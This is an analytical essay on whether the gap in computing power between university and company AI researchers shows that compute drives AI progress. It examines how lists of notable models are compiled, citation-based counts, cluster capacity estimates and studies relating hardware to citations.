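# The compute divide between universities and companies as evidence on what drives AI progress

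## The argument from the compute divide and the explanations that compete with it

The compute divide is the gap in computing power, or "compute", between AI researchers at companies and those at universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named it in *The De-democratization of AI*. As the gap widened, universities' share of important AI systems fell sharply. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), universities produced only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own. Some forecasters think the widening gap caused this decline, and conclude that compute now determines who can make discoveries in AI. Others attribute the companies' lead to the people they hire, their data or their goals, and some of the lead may come from how lists of notable models are compiled.

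### How training became expensive

Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. According to Ahmed and Wahed, nearly everyone in this period used general-purpose processors, so hardware gave neither side much of an advantage and researchers competed mostly on the quality of their algorithms. That changed with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets. After a network trained on graphics chips (GPUs) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, many researchers turned to methods that work better with more hardware.

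Researchers count compute in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a machine performs, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number it can perform each second. A model's training compute is the FLOP used to train the finished version. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or about a thousandfold in five years. Moore's law, the older pattern in which computing power doubles every two years, would have given less than a sixfold increase over five years. Developers therefore had to buy many more chips as well as better ones, and the cost of training widely used models rose to tens of millions of dollars.

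Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, explained in internal emails from 2017 why the big companies had for a time gained little from their extra machines (OpenAI, 2024). A large cluster let Google run many experiments at once, but it could not make a single large experiment run faster, so an academic lab could still compete. Engineers then learned to run one experiment across hundreds of GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that this had made the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed 10 to 100 times larger.

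Investment grew once the returns became predictable. Researchers found scaling laws, which describe how a model's average performance improves regularly as compute, data and model size grow together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that these laws removed much of the risk of investing in large models, since a developer could work out beforehand what performance a given budget would buy.

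Experiment compute is the compute a lab uses to try out ideas, including failed trials, before or apart from the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, the estimates are about 23% and 12%. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the remaining spending also covers items such as generating artificial training data. A shortage of compute would hold back the search for new methods mainly by limiting experiments, but statistics on the compute divide often record only the training compute of published models.

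### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the inference runs as follows.

1. Academia's share of landmark results has fallen. A landmark result is a model or method that some stated rule counts as important, for example because it is widely cited or set a performance record.
2. Academic researchers have much less compute than company researchers.
3. Therefore lack of compute is what now keeps researchers from making important discoveries.
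4. Therefore forecasts of AI progress should rest mainly on forecasts of compute.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of measurement, and people argue more about the size of each than its direction. The main dispute is over step 3, the compute-gating claim.

Tamay Besiroglu, first author of *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, argued in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from labs with many GPUs and seldom from academia, which suggests that hardware is very important to finding them. The paper reports only that the divide "has coincided with" a smaller academic presence in compute-intensive research. In the interview, Besiroglu also cited as evidence that progress in algorithms sped up at about the same time as compute did, and that several of the big recent innovations were ways of using hardware more fully.

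Patel was not persuaded that the link was causal, and pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. The other guest, Ege Erdil, replied that this doesn't contradict a causal link. If research needs both compute and good people, a shortage of either can hold it back, and a lab that wastes its hardware will lose to a better-run rival. The reply is sound, but it weakens the argument from academia, because universities might also be short of something other than compute.

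A newer statement of the inference has the same gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that many of the most notable innovations, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most compute. It concedes in a footnote that the inventors may not have needed much compute, but it considers it telling that they worked at compute-rich labs. The essay also says that those labs probably have the best researchers. Evidence about where the innovations were made therefore cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better researchers.

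Step 4 bears on a disagreement among forecasters about whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to it. There is little direct evidence. Erdil told Patel that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute, and that one researcher who tries to manage with less still benefits from everybody else's experiments. Besiroglu added that a useful test would need very lopsided inputs, which companies avoid because they are inefficient. Universities have many trained researchers and few chips, so they come closer to such a test than most groups inside a company do. This is much of the compute divide's appeal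 as evidence, although nobody assigned researchers to the two sectors at random.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI progress depends on compute may mean that training the largest models requires compute, that finding new methods requires it, or that it matters more than any other input.

The largest models almost certainly need a lot of compute. Scaling laws support this, and it is close to true by definition, since a very large model is one that takes many operations to train.

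The evidence is mixed on whether researchers need large amounts of compute to find algorithmic innovations, which are changes that get better results from the same compute or make better use of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the standard example for the view that they don't. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that bring larger gains at larger scale. The Transformer is one of these, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If so, a small lab could have the right idea but see too little benefit to recognise it. Josephson, in *How fast can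 algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether the key advances need large experiments to prove their worth as a crux of the debate over a software intelligence explosion.

In the 2017 emails, Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly. He added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, so the speed of the hardware determines what researchers can find. His view carries some weight because he was an insider, but the July email also included a request to increase the number of GPUs from 600 to 5,000.

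Showing that compute matters more than every other input is harder still. In February 2016, Sutskever ranked talent above compute, saying that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters "play a less important role". Even the email that asked for more GPUs described OpenAI as short of smart people to try out ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who named talent more often than compute as the limiting factor in choosing projects. Those answers may understate the role of compute, because researchers who have long had small budgets learn to pick projects that fit those budgets.

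Evidence about the largest models settles neither of the stronger claims. A company could get a landmark result by training the first big model with a method that any competent group could have discovered on a few chips. In that case, limited access to compute would not have prevented others from discovering the method. An input can also be necessary without being the binding constraint, which is the input that would raise output most if more of it were available. Every AI experiment needs electricity, for example, but few university labs would publish more if they had a larger supply.

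### The rival explanations

Company researchers differ from academics in more than their hardware. Any other difference that also affects results is a possible confounder, a factor that accompanies compute and can make it look more important than it is. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* attributes the companies' dominance to access to data and human capital as well as computing power.

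The talent explanation holds that companies lead because they have hired the best researchers. Ahmed and Wahed give a reason hiring might matter more in deep learning than elsewhere in computer science. Researchers do not fully understand why the methods work and have written down little of their practical knowledge, so it moves mainly with the people who have it.

Data is another advantage that money alone cannot easily match. Companies with many users collect large datasets through their normal business, and outsiders often cannot get them. The same Epoch AI essay that stresses innovations with larger benefits at scale also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

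The incentives explanation is that academics could compete for more landmark results than they do, but have reasons to work on something else. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a small improvement in a well-explored area can be valuable to a company but offer little of the novelty that academics look for.

The way models were chosen for the list may also produce part of the pattern. Besiroglu and colleagues count a model as notable if it is among the most cited tenth of AI publications of its period, has historical importance, or advances the state of the art. Where bigger models perform better, the last criterion favours whoever can afford them, whether or not they found anything new. A list of models also leaves out advances that are not models, such as theorems. The *AI Index*, which draws on a similar list kept by Epoch AI, warns that people choose the entries by hand and that the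 list is not exhaustive.

These explanations can all be partly right, and they can affect one another. Ahmed and Wahed quote a 2019 White House report according to which industry, with its money, computing facilities and datasets, "exerts a strong pull on academic research and teaching talent". If researchers leave universities to use industry's hardware, compute produces results partly by attracting talent, and a study that compared only equally talented researchers would miss that part of its effect. If they leave for the salaries, talent is a confounder, and a study that ignored it would overestimate the effect of compute. Engineering skill is also hard to separate from compute. Besiroglu and colleagues list the lack of specialist staff to run large clusters among the reasons academics have less compute, so universities given only chips might not be able to use them fully.

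### A formula for research output

Economists describe such problems with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. Ahmed and Wahed use a general one, in which a research group's output rises with its knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build a model of AI research with two inputs. Without its terms for the effect of past discoveries and for the losses when many people work in parallel, the simplest case is:

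$$Y = \theta \, K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

*Y* is the improvement in algorithms over some period, *K* is research compute (roughly the experiment compute defined above), and *L* is research labour. The exponent *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and is the elasticity of output to compute, so one percent more compute, with labour held fixed, raises output by about *γ* percent. If *γ* were one half, doubling the compute would raise output by about 41%. The factor *θ* is productivity, which here includes everything the two inputs leave out, such as better data or a stronger incentive to chase records.

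The fact that large models need compute is not evidence about *γ*, because *Y* measures better methods, not bigger models. Compute helps to find new methods if *γ* is above zero, and it outweighs labour if *γ* is above one half. The talent, data and incentives explanations mean that companies have a higher *θ*, or more skilled labour than a headcount shows. Anyone who ignores these differences and attributes the companies' whole lead to *K* will overestimate *γ*.

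Step 4 needs more than a large *γ*. How much an input adds to growth depends on both its elasticity and how fast it is growing, so compute could drive progress even with a modest *γ* if labour grew slowly. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu's general version drops that assumption and adds a number, *σ*, for how easily one input replaces the other. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort however many researchers, human or artificial, a lab adds, which would make a software intelligence explosion unlikely.

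The explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when one circumstance changes and the others stay as they were.

| Explanation | Academics suddenly gain compute | Strong researchers move to companies | A different rule picks the landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of compute | They find more new methods and train larger models | Their output rises most where experiments are costly | Academia's fall remains |
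| Talent | Little changes unless strong researchers come back | Landmark results move with them, even to companies with modest hardware | Academia's fall remains |
| Private data | Little changes where the key data stay private | Their output rises most where the company has data nobody else has | The fall is smaller in fields with public data |
| Incentives | They use much of it on other questions | They switch to topics that companies value | The fall is smaller on lists that credit theory and analysis |
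| Counting rule | They set more records but find few new methods | More of their work makes the list, though it is no more original | Much of the fall disappears |

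## Counting landmark results and choosing the list

Academia's measured share of landmark results depends heavily on which results qualify, how one classes teams with authors from both sectors, and whether one counts models, papers or ideas. Academia working alone produced none of the notable AI models of 2024 by one published count, but it wrote 42 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 by another.

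### How models get onto the list

Most counts of notable models go back to one dataset. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 "milestone" systems to study the growth of training compute. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. To count as notable, it also needed over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. These criteria are harder to apply to new work, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward. They warn that the dataset has important biases.

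They also left five systems out of their trend lines because these used unusually little compute for their time. That is reasonable in a study of hardware trends, but a list trimmed this way could not show whether small projects still produce important results.

The research institute Epoch AI now maintains the dataset, which has grown to more than 3,700 models, about 1,100 of them marked as notable. The criteria for notability have changed. Epoch AI's earlier *Epoch Database Guide* accepted a model if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, was historically relevant or had significant use. The current documentation raises the citation threshold to 5,000, defines significant use as more than a million monthly users, and lets staff add models they consider equally notable. A model now also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost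 of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Anyone reusing the data should check which version applies, because Epoch AI's overview page still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations.

Epoch AI also searches for candidates differently depending on the period. For models from before 2010, it relies mainly on textbooks and reviews, which record what later researchers found important. For new models, it watches the news, benchmarks and releases from key AI labs. Most of those labs are companies, so a company's new model is likely to enter the list within days, while a university method whose importance becomes clear slowly may enter years later or not at all. Some of the apparent change over time could come from this difference.

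### The main counts

The table gives the best-known counts and the rule behind each. "Alone" means the source classed the work under that sector and not as a collaboration.

| Source | What it counts | Academia alone | Industry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The quarter of notable models that used most compute for their time | About 65% in the early 2010s, about 10% in the early 2020s | About 81% in 2022 |
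| Besiroglu and colleagues | Models of 2022 with over a billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) | 1 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Notable models of 2024 | 0 of 61 | 55 of 61 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Notable models of 2025 | 1 of 95 | 87 of 95 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | The 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 | 42 | 7 |

The count of zero notable academic models for 2024 has become a popular statistic. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite it next to survey evidence that academics have few GPUs. It comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used Epoch AI's data as of March 2025. The report cautions in a footnote that the zero means only that Epoch AI had not identified any academic model as notable, and that academic work often takes longer to gain recognition.

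The warning was justified, at least about the list's completeness. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, lists 98 notable models for 2024, compared with 61 in the previous edition. The count of zero out of 61 therefore comes from an incomplete list. The delay also makes comparisons between neighbouring years unreliable. The 2025 edition put industry's share at 60% for 2023 and about 90% for 2024, but some of that jump may reflect academic papers that had not yet had time to collect citations.

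Even counts for the same year can differ within one edition. The 2026 chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of that chapter lists 59 and 35. Differences of this size are too small to change industry's lead, but they are large compared with an academic count of one.

### Teams with authors from both sectors

Collaborations are common enough that how they are classified can determine whether a trend goes up or down. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, sorted papers at the major machine learning conferences by their authors' employers. The share of papers from academic-only teams fell by 2.9 percentage points a year, while the share from mixed teams rose by 3.6 points a year and the industry-only share barely changed.

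In these figures, industry's share rises by about 3.7 points a year if every paper with a company author counts as industry's, and academia's rises by about 0.7 points a year if every paper with a university author counts as academia's. Both shares rise because academics increasingly wrote papers with company colleagues, and those papers count for both sides.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) criticises two common ways of classifying papers as academic or industry work. Counting any paper with a company author as industry work groups a paper by academics, one of whom also has a company post, with a paper written entirely inside Google. Classifying papers by the first author's employer ignores the hardware and data that a company co-author may have brought to the project. Giziński and colleagues prefer to keep mixed teams as a separate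 group.

Epoch AI classes a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from each sector, so a model by nine company researchers and one professor counts as industry. Universities can therefore take part in notable models without appearing in the academic total. The 2025 edition of the AI Index lists no academic models for 2024, but it credits MIT and the University of California, Berkeley with two notable models each from that year. The 2026 edition credits Tsinghua University with four models from 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, but it classes only one model from that year as academic.

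Author affiliations don't show all industry support. Hagendorff and Meding found that roughly 15% to 20% of papers with only academic authors acknowledged such support. If some of it came as hardware, the "academic" group includes researchers who did not face the full compute divide.

### How a list can build in its answer

The clearest example of a circular test is to choose the largest models and then ask who built them. Companies' share of the ten biggest models, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This is good evidence about who trains big models, but it doesn't show that compute decides who makes discoveries, because the organisations with the most compute would dominate the list even if compute did nothing to help people find new methods.

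The same applies to the fall from 65% to 10% that Besiroglu and colleagues report, since they looked only at the quarter of models that used the most compute. They correctly present it as a result about large-scale models. In the argument from the compute divide, it supports step 2, the claim that academics have less compute, and should not also be used as evidence for step 1, the fall in academia's share of landmark results. It also shows that universities' decline in this group is recent, since in the early 2010s they still trained most of the models that were large by the standards of the day.

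Epoch AI also publishes lists that depend on compute alone. Its "frontier" models were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released, and its "large-scale" models used more than 10^23 FLOP. Readers are unlikely to mistake these for lists of discoveries, but they could more easily overlook the cost test, which admits expensive models to the general list of notable ones whether or not they introduced anything new. Our World in Data's chart *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which uses Epoch AI's data of November 2026, includes models that qualified this way.

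If, for illustration, 43 of industry's 87 notable models of 2025 had qualified on cost alone, removing them would leave 52 models on the list, and academia's share would still be only about 2%. Reclassifying the five collaborations as academic would raise academia's share of the original 95 to only about 6%. If the list greatly understates academia's contribution, the main reason must be that academic results are missing from it, and a stricter cost rule would not add them.

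Selecting models for wide use creates a similar bias. A company with millions of customers can release a model to them as soon as it is ready, while a university lab usually has no product to put it in. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that many models that qualified only through deployment or wide use came from industry, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. They dropped this criterion and kept those based on performance, historical importance and citations. This makes their figures better for comparing the sectors than a count from the full database, although their headline result still selects models by size.

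Most methods are not on the list, because Epoch AI includes only models that someone has trained. It includes SNARC, one of the first machines to learn by trial and error, but excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of machine, even though it considers that work historically significant. It also excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how performance changes with compute that used only small models, because it was not highly cited and did not aim for record results. A lab with few chips could reasonably choose a study of that kind, but would get no credit for it on the list.

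Counting models also gives extra weight to organisations that release them often. OpenAI had 7 notable models in the AI Index for 2024 and 19 in the Index for 2025, but this does not mean it made nearly three times as many discoveries. When a model has several sizes or versions, Epoch AI usually lists the one that used the most compute. A large model may combine methods from many places, but the organisation that trained it gets credit for all of them in the count.

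### Lists that do not select by size

Counting citations is one way to avoid this problem, because a paper can be highly cited whatever the size of its experiments. Stanford HAI sorted each year's 100 most-cited AI papers by sector.

| Year | Academia alone | Industry alone | Academia and industry together | Other combinations and sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
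| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

(The classified papers for 2022 total 98.) Academia led industry in every year, and its share did not fall over the period. In 2024 industry's number fell again, to six, while its share of notable models kept rising. From these figures alone, one would not suspect that universities had been shut out of important research.

The citation list has its own biases, some of which favour academia. Stanford HAI observes that many company labs now publish less often or reveal less when they do, and researchers can't cite methods that companies keep secret. Industry's decline on this list may therefore reflect more secrecy rather than fewer discoveries. The list also begins in 2021, too late to show what happened when the compute divide opened. Academia produced about 85% of all AI publications in 2023, so its 42 papers in the top 100 are fewer than its volume alone would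 predict, although the two figures treat joint papers differently.

Citation counts do not always reflect new ideas, either. The most-cited papers of 2023 included the technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers cite such reports when they use or test the models, even if they learned no new method from the reports.

Giziński and colleagues tried to count ideas directly. They searched the abstracts of AI papers for "memes", by which they mean terms that pass from one paper to another through citation. The score of a term *m* is:

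$$M_m = f_m \times \frac{P(m \text{ appears} \mid \text{a cited paper contains } m)}{P(m \text{ appears} \mid \text{no cited paper contains } m)}$$

Here *f* is the share of abstracts that contain the term. The fraction compares how often authors use the term after citing a paper that contains it with how often they use it otherwise. For example, a technical term might occur in 1% of abstracts. If 30% of the papers that cite an earlier use repeat it, compared with 0.5% of other papers, the fraction is 60 and the score is 0.6. A stock phrase might occur in 10% of abstracts, but if 11% of the papers that cite an earlier use repeat it, compared with 10% of other papers, its score is only 0.11.

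Giziński and colleagues then calculated the numerator separately for cited papers from large technology companies, from universities and from mixed teams. The most contagious ideas were spread about equally among the three groups, and papers with authors from both large technology companies and academia were cited most. They conclude that talk of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple. However, their method shows which group's papers help a term spread, and this may not be the group that invented the idea. For example, a term coined by a university researcher may catch on only after Google uses it.

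Test-of-time awards are closer to what people usually mean by a landmark. Conferences give them to papers that have had a lasting influence, often about ten years after publication, and a small theoretical paper can win. *CausalCite* (2023), which proposes a new citation-based measure of a paper's influence, lists 72 winners from ten leading AI conferences and uses them to check the measure. Three example winners scored 10 to 100 times higher on it than ordinary papers.

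NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, gave the award to ten papers from 2017 to 2025. These papers are a convenient example because the committee that chose them had no reason to select by compute. The table classifies each paper by its authors' employers, treating the French public research institute Inria as academic. Papers with both company and academic authors count as industry under one rule and as academia under the other.

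| Winning paper and year of publication | Authors' employers | Any company author means industry | Any university author means academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, a shortcut for a family of learning methods (2007) | Intel, Caltech | Industry | Academia |
| Trade-offs of large-scale learning (2007) | NEC, Google | Industry | Industry |
| Dual averaging, an optimisation method (2009) | Microsoft | Industry | Industry |
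| Online learning for topic models (2010) | Princeton, Inria | Academia | Academia |
| Hogwild!, a way to train on many processors at once (2011) | University of Wisconsin | Academia | Academia |
| AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner (2012) | University of Toronto | Academia | Academia |
| Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers (2013) | Google | Industry | Industry |
| Generative adversarial networks, which produce images (2014) | University of Montreal | Academia | Academia |
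| Sequence-to-sequence learning, used in translation (2014) | Google | Industry | Industry |
| Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in images (2015) | Microsoft, with an intern from a Chinese university | Industry | Academia |
| **Academia's share** | | **40%** | **60%** |

Reclassifying two mixed papers is enough to turn an industry majority into an academic one. Under Epoch AI's 30% rule, the random features paper would count as a collaboration, because each sector supplied one of its two authors, and Faster R-CNN would count as industry, because the intern was one of four authors. Academia would then have 40%, industry 50% and collaborations 10%.

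Either share is a rough estimate because it rests on only ten papers from one conference. The newest paper dates from 2015, so the awards cannot show whether academia's share of lasting contributions has fallen since then. An author's employer can also be a misleading sign of how much compute a paper needed. The two company papers from 2007 and 2009 that had no university author are mainly mathematical and could have been written with very modest hardware.

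## Measuring the compute gap and comparing papers across it

An author's employer only roughly indicates how much hardware a paper used, so several research groups have measured the hardware directly. They find that a typical paper uses only a few GPUs, and that papers with more hardware get somewhat more citations. Companies and universities differ far more in the hardware they use for their largest projects, but few of those projects appear at the conferences these groups studied.

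### What researchers can use

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the peak theoretical speed, in FLOP/s, of the hardware reported in papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with at least one industry author reported hardware about five times as fast as other teams did. About 30% of these industry teams had faster hardware than the best academic set-ups, while some had hardware no faster than that of academics.

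The number of papers behind this comparison is unclear. A figure caption mentions 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the researchers could work out the training compute of only 109 models. The 2,333 papers are probably the whole conference, since Besiroglu and colleagues say elsewhere that 65 papers made up about 3% of it. The fivefold gap also appears to be a ratio of averages, which a few very large set-ups can push up. It groups mixed teams with industry.

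Allen and Taufer cite a small 2024 survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues), in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited participants by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions responded, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could keep four GPUs for days, and the better-equipped could keep four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. These figures are for one person or project, so a whole lab may have more.

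Academics are better off than the 85% figure suggests, because most use machines their university owns, which is usually cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s, then a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Even so, two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower. About 41% could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of an experiment however many GPUs the university owns.

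Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such hardware would take to train several published models, by timing a few training steps and extrapolating to full runs. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings, or 18 days with the best combination of efficiency techniques. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days. An academic with four GPUs can therefore train one small language model, but can't practically run a study that compares dozens of them.

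Few companies publish how much compute each researcher uses. OpenAI has published part of this information, the value of the AI its research staff use through coding agents, which are models that write and test code with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

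A researcher who spends $2,400 a day would spend about $85,000, the price of a machine with four A100s, in 35 days, and $600,000 over 250 working days. Seventy-six such researchers would spend about as much as the $45.5 million that Allen and Taufer give as the yearly research spending of a US university computing department at the 90th percentile.

This comparison mixes different things, however. OpenAI's costs may be below its list prices, and it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. More importantly, the money pays for agents that do some of the work of researchers and programmers. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. In the production function, this spending therefore partly raises research labour, *L*, rather than compute for experiments, *K*. OpenAI's experiment compute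 is additional to this spending.

### A year on a large university cluster

Universities also differ greatly in their access to compute. UT Austin's *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025) announced that the university would reserve more than 1,000 GPUs for its generative AI centre. One respondent in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues worked at a liberal arts college that had only four desktop GPUs. Even on shared national machines in the United States, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer.

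Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the country, with 1,144 GPUs. A rough calculation shows how far it would get with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number for a very large company model. Suppose that every GPU were an H100, a newer chip than the A100 with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Suppose also that training achieved 40% of that peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. In a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the cluster would perform

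$$1{,}144 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run would take about seven years, with no other work on the cluster. No single researcher gets the whole cluster, though. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several users may share, to 96. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reports that the institute can set aside nearly 400 H200s for large projects. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same peak speed.

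| Hardware, at 40% of peak speed | FLOP in a year | Years to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Kempner cluster, if all H100s | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 400 H200s for one large project | 5.0 × 10^24 | 20 |
| 96 H100s, the limit for an account | 1.2 × 10^24 | 80 |
| 16 H100s, the limit for a user | 2.0 × 10^23 | 500 |
| Four A100s, as in the 2024 survey | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6,400 |

The estimate for the whole cluster could be too high or too low. The cluster actually has 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 older A100s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s, and the last two kinds are slower than the H100 at this sort of training. But the institute gives the cluster's total speed as 1.79 × 10^18 FLOP/s, well above the 1.13 × 10^18 assumed here. Manufacturers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic, which may explain the difference. If the higher figure applied to training, the run would take about four and a half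 years.

The Harvard Crimson also reports that Harvard may spend about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, said the new cluster would let researchers use many GPUs for months on one project, work he described as largely absent from academia.

The same cluster looks much bigger when measured by how many small experiments it can run. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four H100s could train Pythia-1B in eight days. At that rate, the cluster's 808 H100s and H200s could train such a model about 9,000 times in a year. Most searches for a new method would need far fewer runs at this scale, although some methods may show their value only in larger models.

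### Whether papers with more hardware do better

The largest study of this question covers 13,921 papers from the main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a language model to find the GPUs that each paper mentioned. They multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed, and took the largest set-up in each paper as that paper's hardware capability. On 400 papers that people had labelled, the extraction scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the chip and the number right.

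Among papers that gave enough detail, the median compute capability rose from about 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s. Papers with industry authors had a higher median and appeared more often among the best-equipped.

Chen and colleagues ranked each year's papers from 2020 to 2023 by hardware. The top fifth had 84% to 90% of all the reported hardware capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If hardware had made no difference, a fifth of the papers would have had about 20% of the citations, so the well-equipped papers did better than average, but not nearly as well as their share of the hardware might suggest. About 14.5% of them were among the most-cited tenth of papers from the same year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others.

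Well-equipped teams may also work on more popular topics or have more members. Chen and colleagues therefore used regressions to compare papers on the same topic from the same year and conference, adjusting for the number of authors and organisations. The citation results use 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, so that each had some time to collect citations.

| Outcome | Average difference with ten times the hardware |
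|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic and from the same year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank by the database OpenAlex's own method | 1.3 points higher, but possibly zero |
| Expected number of citations | 61% higher |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Chance of an award | 0.9 percentage points higher, but possibly zero |

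The first row means that a paper with 40 GPUs instead of four would rank, on average, at about the 53rd or 54th percentile instead of the 50th. Hardware also predicts an individual paper's rank poorly, because adding it to the model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. An input can raise the average but predict individual results badly if many other things affect them.

The 61% rise in citations is harder to dismiss. Average citation counts depend heavily on a few very successful papers, while percentile ranks barely distinguish a small lead from an enormous one. Both results could hold if extra hardware is associated more with an occasional big success than with better papers in general. A 61% rise for ten times the hardware corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2, since 10^0.2 is about 1.6. This is not an estimate of *γ*, the elasticity in the production function, because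 citations are not the same as better methods and the associations may reflect confounders.

Chen and colleagues tested some of those confounders on a slightly smaller set of papers. In that set, ten times the hardware was associated with a difference of 3.1 points in rank. The difference fell only to 2.7 points when they controlled for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the visibility of their institutions and the kind of collaboration. Better-known authors therefore explain little of this small association. But a researcher's record is an imperfect measure of talent, especially for students with few earlier papers.

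*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers foundation model research, where compute should matter more. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Of 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, the study identified 5,889 on such models. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number the typical academic in the 2024 survey could get.

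Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between a paper's compute and whether its senior author worked at a university or a company. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs but more strongly related to the hardware's speed, and industry institutions dominated the high end of the speed scale. Counting GPUs hides differences in speed, which can be large. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, an A100 can perform about 310 trillion operations a second and a desktop RTX 3090 only about 70 trillion.

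### What the hardware reports leave out

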